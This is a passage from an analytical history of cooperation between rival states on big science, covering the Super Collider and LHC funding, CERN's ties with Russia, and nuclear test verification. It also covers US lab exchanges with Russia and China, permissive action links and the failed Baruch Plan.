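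In these exchanges, the side with the more powerful accelerator got better terms. In 1967 CERN made economic concessions to gain access to Serpukhov. Fermilab reached 200 GeV in March 1972, and CERN was planning a 300 GeV machine. When Soviet physicists negotiated access to that machine in 1975, CERN expected them to contribute.

Some physicists hoped to go further and build a "world accelerator". In 1974 Fermilab's director, Robert Wilson, proposed merging his laboratory, CERN and Serpukhov into one institute under a "super-council". As Hof and colleagues recount, the main obstacle was political, because governments wanted an advantage over each other while physicists wanted higher energies. In 1970 American officials had tried to plan the next generation of machines with the Soviet Union but without Western Europe, and the Soviet Academy had refused. Although accelerators had little military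 value, prestige kept w, the weight each state put on its rivals' gains, high enough to prevent a merger.

### The Super Collider as an American project

In 1983 physicists at CERN discovered the W and Z particles, which carry one of the basic forces of nature, and many American physicists concluded that they had lost their lead. President Reagan's administration wanted to reassert American supremacy by building a conspicuous machine, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). Reagan approved the Super Collider in January 1987. The next day his energy secretary called it "an American project" with American leadership, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013), but the Energy Department planned to seek as much foreign money as possible.

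The department passed up at least one chance to bring in a partner early. One proposed site crossed the border from New York into Canada, and Canada would have supplied cheap electricity. An official ruled the site out because it would have had an unfair advantage over sites within a single state.

| Date | Estimated cost of the Super Collider |
|---|---|
| 1982 | $2 billion to $3 billion, a very preliminary figure |
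| 1987 | $5.3 billion |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion |
| May 1993 | More than $11 billion |

The 1987 estimate of $4.4 billion for the Superconducting Super Collider left out future inflation, so the many accounts that compare it with later figures exaggerate the increase. Some of the later growth came from accounting and budget cuts. Rezendes (1993) testified for GAO in *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* that the 1991 estimate of $8.25 billion had left out $1.2 billion for detectors, land and other items. President Clinton then proposed to spend less each year and finish three years later, which would add at least $1.6 billion. Those two items bring the total to just over $11 billion, before any overruns by contractors.

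The Department of Energy hoped that foreign countries would pay $1.7 billion. Webre had warned in 1988 that even supporters thought the department was too optimistic about outside money. The table combines figures from GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) and AIP.

| Country | Sought, pledged or under discussion ($ million) | Agreed by September 1992 ($ million) |
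|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,355 | 0 |
| Russia | 63 | 9.3 |
| Canada | 50 | 0 |
| India | 50 | 1.0 |
| China | 36 | 4.5 |
| South Korea | 32 | 0 |

Even the $15 million or so in the last column was mostly savings on work the United States bought abroad. It paid Russian and Chinese laboratories about half of what the same work would have cost at home and counted the difference as a foreign contribution. South Korea wanted a guaranteed chance to bid for a contract to make magnets, but the department refused and the talks stalled. Western Europe had committed its money to CERN.

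That left Japan, whose officials told GAO they were studying whether the Super Collider could become an international project instead of an American one. They wanted to see strong support from Congress before deciding, but many members of Congress wanted to see foreign money first. In 1990 the House had passed a bill requiring foreign countries to pay 20 percent of the cost. By January 1993 the department was confident of only $400 million in foreign contributions.

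Congress cancelled the Super Collider in October 1993, after the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million. Workers had finished about a fifth of the underground construction. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) lists the missing foreign money as one of many causes, along with the rising cost, the budget deficit, poor bookkeeping and the many new representatives who had promised to cut spending. The space station had some of the same problems but survived. AIP attributed its survival partly to its jobs, which were more numerous and spread over more of the country.

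### Outside money for the Large Hadron Collider

CERN planned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a smaller machine than the Super Collider, for a 27-kilometer tunnel it was already building for another accelerator. By 1988 it had informally invited the United States to join. Webre estimated that year that joining would cost $0.6 billion to $1 billion, compared with at least $4.5 billion for the Super Collider.

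CERN's members could not comfortably pay for the LHC alone either. According to Riordan (2016), a historian of the Super Collider, CERN's governing council insisted on commitments from Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States before it gave final approval in 1996. The American commitment was still uncertain. In March 1997 Representative Joe Barton of Texas, which had lost the Super Collider, began a campaign against the planned payment. *Revised LHC deal quiets congress* reported that negotiators then revised the agreement to guarantee American scientists a role in research on the machine.

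The two sides signed on December 8, 1997. The United States promised $531 million over eight years, of which $450 million came from the Department of Energy and $81 million from the National Science Foundation. Fermilab (1997) set out the terms, under which the whole contribution took the form of goods and services:

- $200 million was for the accelerator. Three American national laboratories would use $110 million of this to design and build systems for the places where the beams collide, and the other $90 million would go to American companies.
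- $331 million was for components of the two main detectors.

At the meeting where the United States signed, CERN made it an observer but not a member. SSTI reports that the American teams finished their share on budget and ahead of schedule, and puts the project's cost at $5.89 billion. The United States contributed about 9 percent of that, and American scientists became the largest national group working on the machine.

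The LHC also had serious problems. Riordan reports that its cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and dozens of its magnets failed in 2008. But CERN's members dealt with these problems in the council, which usually works by consensus, and no single parliament could cancel the machine in an annual vote. In 2012 physicists used the LHC to discover the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the origin of mass. Finding it had been a main goal of both projects.

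### Why countries paid for one machine and not the other

Burton Richter, who directed the Stanford accelerator laboratory at the time, called it "a very bad mistake" to seek foreign money only after the Americans had settled the Super Collider's design. Riordan similarly thinks talk of American leadership left other countries only the role of junior partners. Their explanation fits Japan's question to GAO and the example of CERN, whose member states approve the design, share control and pay most of the bill.

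This account fits the LHC's outside partners less well. They joined after CERN had chosen the tunnel and basic design, and the United States had no vote on CERN's council. They did control their own part of the work. American laboratories designed the systems they supplied, and American companies received a known share of the orders. South Korea had asked the Super Collider's managers for much less, and they had refused.

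Partners also need to get something for their money that they could not get for free. Physicists publish their results, and large laboratories have traditionally let foreign researchers use their machines. GAO noted that other nations would have access to the Super Collider, which the department treated as a reason for them to pay, but it was equally a reason not to. The United States was in the same position at CERN. American physicists already worked there, and Webre expected them to take part in the LHC whether or not their government helped build it. The revised agreement of 1997 guaranteed the access that had been an informal custom, so Congress would be paying for something the United States did not already have.

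S, the saving from sharing, therefore depends on what a partner would otherwise have done. Without sharing, Europe's smaller states would have had no leading machine. Japan was not going to build an $8 billion collider itself, so paying for part of an American one would have saved it nothing. It also faced a large D, since Congress might cancel the project after Japan had paid, as happened to Texas.

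These are only two machines, and they differed in other ways. The Super Collider was three times as large as the LHC, and its builders had to build a new laboratory in open country, while CERN reused a tunnel and had an experienced staff. The Super Collider also needed more from its foreign partners. Even the American contribution to the LHC was less than half of what the Department of Energy had wanted from Japan. Early consultation might have brought in more money for the Super Collider, but it would not have fixed the bookkeeping.

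### CERN's break with Russia

CERN continued its exchanges with the Soviet Union after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, but it ended its cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, an associate member. It suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion began in February 2022 (Physics Today, 2024). In December 2023 the council confirmed that it would let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. They ended on June 27, 2024, for Belarus and on November 30 for Russia. By then fewer than 350 scientists involved with CERN still belonged to Russian institutes, according to blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

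The break applies to institutions, not nationality. CERN still works with Russian and Belarusian scientists employed elsewhere, and it kept its agreement with the Dubna institute, which is in Russia but belongs to several states (CERN, 2023). But that relationship is much reduced. Meduza (2024) reports that CERN and Dubna barred each other's scientists from their councils and committees, cancelled joint conferences and gave up observer status in each other's organizations.

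CERN could break with Russia more easily than the space station's partners could. Russia had helped build the LHC, but CERN already had the parts and could run the machine without Russian institutes.

### The next collider

In the summer of 2026 CERN shut down the LHC for a four-year upgrade that will greatly increase the number of collisions (Digital Journal, *World's largest particle smasher halts for upgrade*, 2026). CERN wants to follow it with the Future Circular Collider, in a new tunnel about 91 kilometers around. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, describes the scientific case as settled but not the funding. In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported that CERN faced difficult negotiations over the cost, about €16 billion. That is more than ten years of contributions from all its members combined, and those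 contributions also have to keep the existing laboratory running. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, warns that construction is far from guaranteed. CERN will probably need outside partners even more than it did in the 1990s.

China has planned a similar machine, the Circular Electron Positron Collider, with a ring of about 100 kilometers. In late 2025 Wang Yifang, the physicist who has led the project, said that the government had not included it in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. He intended to propose it again in 2030. If Europe approved its own collider before then, he said, China would give up its machine and seek to join the European one.

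## Scientists in the nuclear weapons laboratories

Scientists from rival states find it much harder to cooperate on nuclear weapons work than on fusion or particle physics, because nuclear weapons have never lost their strategic value. Even so, governments have sometimes let weapons designers meet their foreign counterparts, visit their test sites and work with them. American laboratories held such exchanges with both Russia and China in the 1990s. The Russian exchanges lasted about 20 years and made a large amount of nuclear material more secure, while the exchange with China's weapons laboratory collapsed within five years.

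### Pugwash and Soviet policy

The best-known network began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. They came as private individuals, although the Soviet participants needed their government's permission to travel. The Pugwash Conferences have continued since then and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

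The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts like these changed Soviet policy on missile defense and nuclear testing. In January 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann told a Pugwash meeting in India that missile defenses would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet officials found this strange, and Premier Alexei Kosygin was still defending missile defense in 1967. But Soviet scientists took the argument home, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited such defenses.

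Evangelista attributed the scientists' influence to how the Soviet government worked. Very few people could reach the top leaders, but a scientist who persuaded one of them might see policy change quickly, since no parliament or free press could block it. American scientists could reach officials much more easily, but they then had to overcome many opponents.

Critics reply that the contacts worked only when leaders were already receptive. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that economic decline was pushing the Soviet Union to retreat from the Cold War whatever its advisers believed. Evgeny Velikhov, the fusion physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, was already meeting American scientists in the early 1980s, before Gorbachev took power, but those meetings achieved much less than later ones. Evangelista's theory also requires a receptive leader, so the two sides disagree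 mainly about what such a leader would have done without the scientists.

Nuclear testing is one of Evangelista's best cases. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and maintained the moratorium for 19 months, although the United States refused to join. Evangelista gives scientists and other activists some of the credit. The moratorium was a modest military sacrifice, however. The Soviet Union still carried out 61 underground explosions from 1984 through 1987, against 62 by the United States (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

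### How to measure a rival's explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions well enough to verify compliance.

The negotiators had planned to rely on seismic waves, the vibrations that an explosion sends through the Earth. A seismologist measures the size of the first waves to arrive, corrects for distance and averages the readings from many stations to get a magnitude, M. An equation links this to the yield q in kilotons:

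M = A + B log q + bias correction

The constants A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for differences in rock. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy, but the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces stronger waves there. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

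American analysts knew they needed to correct their estimates of the size of Soviet tests. To avoid underestimating them, they used a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Tests near the limit therefore looked like violations, and throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" cheating.

Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. They said seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. It is equally likely to measure above 600, so a cheater could not rely on getting a low measurement.

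Combining several seismic methods could also improve the measurements. An explosion produces several kinds of seismic wave, and the measurements of each kind have independent random errors. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, combining them gives a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 are together accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Some of the waves are too weak to measure reliably from far away, so combining the methods required stations inside the Soviet Union.

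Private scientists arranged to monitor the Soviet test site before the American government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the site in Kazakhstan. Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy, was the main Soviet sponsor. The Soviet Union also set off chemical explosions of known size so that the scientists could calibrate their measurements for the area. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) reproduces the recording of one of these explosions, equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT. The explosion is clear in the recording, made 255 kilometers away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at about the same time.

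NRDC spent $3 million on a matching experiment in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*. The experiment tested high-frequency waves, which can help distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake or mine blast. NRDC's director compared relying on low frequencies alone to identifying a melody from its bass notes.

In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey put 12 seismic stations of its own in the Soviet Union. Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

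### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave close to the bomb. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one nuclear explosion at its test site with equipment of this kind. The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17 and the second in Kazakhstan on September 14. The American method worked in four steps:

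1. The host drilled a hole for the nuclear device and another about ten meters away.
2. The visitors lowered an electrical cable into the second hole.
3. When the device exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable, and a recorder tracked how fast it was getting shorter over a few thousandths of a second.
4. The visitors worked out the speed of the shock wave and, from that and the properties of the rock, the yield.

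The Reagan administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within 30 percent, but this depended on knowing the layout precisely. At a depth of 700 meters, a one-meter error in the distance between cable and bomb would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The device's position inside its canister mattered even more, because a device at one end could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. To get an accurate estimate, visitors therefore needed to learn something about how the host had set up its test.

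The cable also lay close enough to pick up electrical signals from the explosion that might reveal how the weapon worked. Engineers added equipment that blocked those signals from the visitors' recorders but let through the later shock-wave data. Distant seismic stations don't pose this problem, so the American government was asking both sides to accept a greater risk of leaking secrets than the older seismic method required.

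In Nevada, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. If 140 was right, CORRTEX was off by 11 to 16 percent, well within its stated accuracy. One explosion cannot show which method is better. For the Soviet test, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) estimated 118 kilotons in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, using four stations within 750 kilometers.

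The two governments had also exchanged the yields of earlier tests for calibration. The United States refused to publish the Soviet figures, even though NRDC said Moscow had agreed to their release. This secrecy made it harder for outside scientists to challenge the official view of seismic monitoring.

In June 1990 the two countries signed new verification rules that allowed both the cable method and seismic stations on each other's territory. The Senate unanimously approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on September 25. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test a month later, before the treaties took effect that December, so American inspectors never used the cable to check a Soviet test under the treaties.

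Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the administration promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs advance access to the site, so it cannot detect a secret test. Both had a stake in the argument, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for NRDC. But Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues" because they would slow the movement toward a ban. Soviet weapons scientists may have welcomed CORRTEX for the same reason. Unlike the scientists Pugwash had brought together, who wanted to restrain the arms race, the scientists who ran the tests had their own work to protect.

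Seismologists kept building their own network. In April 1988 an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey agreed on a joint program with the Soviet Academy, and by 1993 they had 11 stations operating across the former Soviet Union. These stations were much better suited to a complete ban. Most nuclear powers signed such a ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996.

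### Russian laboratories after the Soviet collapse

The 1988 experiment also introduced American and Soviet weapons scientists to each other. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of the main weapons laboratories in the United States and Russia visited each other's sites. Russian scientists had gone months with little pay, and American officials feared that some might sell their knowledge or uranium.

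The laboratories began with basic science, such as using explosives to create very strong magnetic fields. In 1994 they turned to the security of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Soviet system for protecting these materials had depended on closed cities, armed guards and fear of the secret police, and many sites had no accurate inventory. American and Russian specialists installed radiation detectors at the gates, put seals on the containers and set up computerized accounts. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement that let the laboratories exchange unclassified information on the safety and security of warheads.

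A much larger government effort paid for most of the hardware. In 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. By the end of 2012, according to a tally by Lugar's office, the Nunn-Lugar program had helped deactivate about 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 land-based intercontinental missiles, nearly 700 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996.

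The program was only partly responsible for these numbers. Arms control treaties already required many of the cuts, and Russia would have scrapped some aging weapons anyway. American money sped up the work and let American officials observe it. The effect of the laboratory exchanges is harder to measure because their main product was security. No one has found a large theft of bomb material from Russia in the years since, but several small thefts in the early 1990s were discovered, and others may have gone undetected.

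The cooperation weakened as Russia recovered. Its security services tightened control over visits, and its officials disliked being treated as recipients of aid. The warhead safety agreement lapsed in the mid-2000s. In 2013 Russia let the main Nunn-Lugar agreement expire and accepted a narrower one. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended many contacts between the laboratories, and that December Russia told American officials that it would end most of the remaining joint security work. By then the scientists had known each other for more than 20 years, but their governments no longer valued the exchange enough to protect it.

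### Locks that a rival should have

Around 1960, the United States developed the first permissive action links (PALs), which keep a nuclear weapon locked until someone enters the right code. It then kept weapons at allied bases in Europe with very few guards. Early PALs were fairly simple combination locks. Later versions sat deep inside the warhead, accepted several different codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

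A state has good reason to want its rival to have such locks. If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without orders, or terrorists had stolen a Soviet bomb, Americans might have died however well the United States protected its own weapons. Sharing a lock doesn't make the rival's bombs more powerful, but a rival with better control over its weapons may feel able to keep more of them ready to fire.

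In the early 1960s the United States decided that the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons mattered more than keeping its own safety technology secret. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, gave a speech in December 1962 describing the idea of permissive action links (PALs), which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. American scientists reportedly passed on more information through informal contacts, including the Pugwash conferences. The Soviet Union could then develop its own PALs.

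China asked for help with PALs two decades later. In 1982, Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. Hecker recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Agnew's hosts gave him free access to the base and asked for the technology. The US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. This reading was questionable, because the treaty bars help to states without nuclear weapons and counts China as a nuclear-weapon state.

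Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994, from conversations with Chinese scientists, that China relied on strict handling rules to keep its weapons safe. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design standard that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. They also thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

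### The exchange with China

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start both the Russian and the Chinese exchanges, so he knows the subject well and has a reputation to defend. He traces the Chinese exchange to personal contacts. Ray Nix, a Los Alamos physicist, and Yang Fujia, a physicist from Shanghai, worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Yang visited Los Alamos with a delegation in 1978 and spent the next 16 years introducing its scientists to people in China's weapons program. In 1990 he arranged for five Americans to visit the Chinese test site. Two were weapons scientists, and the Chinese knew that the other three worked in intelligence.

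The State Department approved a formal exchange in July 1994. That October, Hecker and four colleagues went to Sichuan province to visit the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Its scientists were friendly and candid but did not mention that China was conducting a nuclear test that week.

Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, as he had in Russia. Officials in Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea, so they restricted the exchange to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Six government bodies supervised it. The restricted scope suited American policy but offered little to the Chinese laboratory. Its former director, Hu Side, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting materials and related subjects. Workshops began in 1996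 and joint projects in 1997. The main achievement came in June 1998, when a Chinese civilian institute hosted a week-long demonstration in Beijing of a complete system for guarding and counting nuclear materials.

The exchange ended over accusations of espionage. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA documents showing that China had secret information about American warheads, including the W88, an advanced design for submarine missiles. In 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. Newspapers focused on Los Alamos and one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee. The government held Lee in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information.

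Admiral David Jeremiah led an expert panel that reviewed the evidence on behalf of American intelligence agencies. The panel agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons research. It thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to have copied American warheads. It also recommended weighing the benefits of laboratory contacts before abandoning them, but Congress was unwilling to do so.

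The timing supports the exchange's defenders, because the informant came forward two years before the first joint project, so what he revealed could not have come from the projects. But Chinese scientists had been visiting American weapons laboratories since 1978, and no public evidence rules out those visits as the source.

Hecker's account also suggests a kind of leakage that the Cox Report mostly missed. He thinks China cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories recruit people, test computer models and combine science with weapons work. In his view, this knowledge lasts much longer than any design. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory in a similar way. If he is right, the open, legal visits gave China something more valuable than stolen documents, though China also gained this kind of knowledge from American universities and published research. He believes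 the United States gained enough in return, mainly a rare view of the Chinese program and better security for Chinese nuclear materials.

### The two words that kept the exchange closed

China broke off contact with the American nuclear laboratories after the Cox Report, but both sides soon wanted to resume it. In January 2004 Hu told Hecker that he supported new cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the earlier exchange had been legal and mutually beneficial.

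Linton Brooks, the official in charge of the American weapons laboratories, favored resuming the work. He could get Washington to accept the word "legal" but not "beneficial", because the Cox Report had convinced too many people that only China had gained. Qian would not give way either. The report had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists by suggesting to their own public that they owed their success to theft.

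Cooperation continued with Chinese civilian institutes, where there was less to fear. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive materials. The two countries later built a nuclear security training center near Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and kept in touch with Hu's colleagues through unofficial workshops. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the program Stanford ran from 2014 to 2020, which included work on preventing nuclear and radiological terrorism.

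According to Hecker, China's weapons laboratory has worked with Russia's since the early 1990s, more on weapons science than on safety. By staying away from the Chinese laboratory, the United States gave up its own insight into China's program but did not isolate it.

### Ding's explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares several of these episodes in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He asks why the United States managed to share nuclear safety and security technology with some rivals but not others, even when it had reason to help all of them.

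Ding's answer depends on how complex the technology is. Engineers can learn the principle of a simple lock from a speech or a short paper. Modern PALs and systems for protecting warheads also involve tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people cannot fully write down. To pass it on, specialists have to work together, as Soviet physicists did when they went to CERN to learn how to use its equipment. But working on a warhead's locks also brings specialists close to its secrets, so they need enough trust and experience with each other to know what they can safely discuss. Ding therefore expects complex transfers to succeed only when the two scientific communities already have strong ties.

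This fits his cases well. In the early 1960s the United States could give the Soviet Union the basic idea of PALs with very little contact. Complex cooperation on warhead security succeeded with Russia in the 1990s, when the laboratories had close relations, but failed with China, where relations were newer and more restricted. After 2001 American officials also considered sharing PALs with Pakistan, but instead provided simpler help, such as fences and detection equipment.

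The theory explains how two governments may both want a transfer and still be unable to carry it out safely, which the comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. But strong scientific ties and good political conditions tended to occur together. Russia was weak and had already tested 715 weapons to China's 45, so American scientists could treat the Russians as equals and had fewer secrets to lose. China was rising and had much more to learn. Washington would probably have been warier of China even if the scientists had been old friends. Agnew's case also suggests that scientific ties were not enough. He had good contacts and wanted to help, but the Department of Energy refused before anyone had to work out how to transfer the technology.

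### Whether networks cause cooperation

Most of these cases suggest that networks of scientists carry out cooperation after governments permit it. The clearest test is the attempt to revive the Chinese exchange. The scientists still knew each other, the heads of both weapons programs were willing to resume, and Barack Obama endorsed the idea during his 2008 campaign, but the attempt failed over a disagreement about one sentence in a letter. The Russian exchange also ended when the governments fell out, even though the ties between the laboratories were much stronger.

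The seismic stations of 1986 are the best evidence that scientists played a larger role. NRDC and the Soviet Academy put American instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site before the two governments could agree on anything similar. The stations showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitors and gave seismologists data that officials had said they lacked. Gorbachev still had to allow the stations, and the Reagan administration still preferred its cable method, but the scientists had made one objection to a test ban much harder to defend.

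Networks also affect how quickly governments can act. American and Russian laboratory directors could visit each other within two months of the Soviet collapse partly because their staffs had met in 1988. If they had needed several years to get acquainted, they would have missed the period when Russian nuclear material was most at risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from PALs that contact between experts now may be critical to cooperation later.

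Unofficial contact between the United States and China continues on a small scale. In July 2026 American and Chinese experts met for two days at the nuclear security center near Beijing. NTI (2026), the American nonprofit that helped organize the meeting, says strategic competition has derailed official work on the subject. A review that Hecker cites found that earlier unofficial talks had helped each side understand the other's nuclear doctrine and terminology but had not led to lasting policy changes.

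## Programs that stayed national

Leaders have also made serious offers to share technologies that stayed national. Between 1946 and 2003, governments discussed joint control of atomic energy, joint missile defense, a joint missile-warning center and a joint satellite navigation system, but none of these became a joint program between rivals. Communications satellites had a mixed outcome, because the United States built a joint system with its partners while the Soviet bloc built another.

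### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, led the group that drafted an American proposal. The group's main technical adviser was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

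Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not think inspection alone would work, because most steps toward a power plant are also steps toward a bomb. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. National governments could still do harmless work under license. Cheating would be easier to recognize, since any dangerous plant outside the Authority would be illegal whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries so no state would end up with most of them if the system broke down.

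President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. In his June 14 speech to the commission, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain punishment for violators and wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only once an adequate control system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed nearly the reverse order.

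| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium | All states ban atomic weapons |
| Next | The Authority takes over mines and dangerous plants | States destroy existing bombs within three months |
| Last | The United States gives up its bombs | States set up controls, subject to the veto |

Each order protected the state that proposed it. If the process broke down halfway through Baruch's stages, the United States would still have its bombs and would know where the Soviet uranium was. If it broke down halfway through Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking Moscow to disclose both before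 the United States decided whether to go ahead.

Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, though it was probably the least important issue. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real punishment would be war, which any country could start without a Security Council vote. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

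Inspection was a harder problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. Inspectors would have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, and American bombers could then have attacked those plants. According to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress, the Soviet government also wanted to hide how weak the war had left the country. A committee of scientists from the commission's member states reported in autumn 1946 that they saw no scientific reason why control could not work, but they had deliberately left politics out of their assessment.

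The Soviet position shifted a little in November 1946, when Stalin agreed to propose permanent international control with its own inspectors. A scientific adviser had warned that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. The historian David Holloway describes the shift in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, drawing on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Holloway doubts that it shows any wish for a deal. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and he wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly.

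American officials disagreed about how long that monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had managed wartime science, thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought 20 years was more likely. His estimate gave Washington less reason to bargain, since a 20-year lead is worth much more than a four-year one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

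In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Bernard Baruch's proposals for international control of atomic energy. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The commission worked on two more reports before the General Assembly agreed to suspend the talks in November 1949.

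Historians still disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. In their view, clearer thinking in Washington would not have changed the result. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides, or Stalin's death in 1945 and more accommodating successors.

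James Chace took the opposite view in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, a 1996 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. After Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had come to believe that the United States should work out controls with Moscow, and Acheson supported him. Chace thought this approach might well have led to an agreement to check the spread of nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer also regretted that the United States had not dealt directly with the Soviet leaders. He described Baruch's plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026).

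Stimson's approach would surely have offended Moscow less than Baruch's. But Stalin started his crash program before Stimson put the idea to Truman in September 1945, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Gromyko had a reputation to protect, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The evidence still favors their reading. Each side put so much weight (w) on its rival's gain that almost no saving or political benefit could have made up for it.

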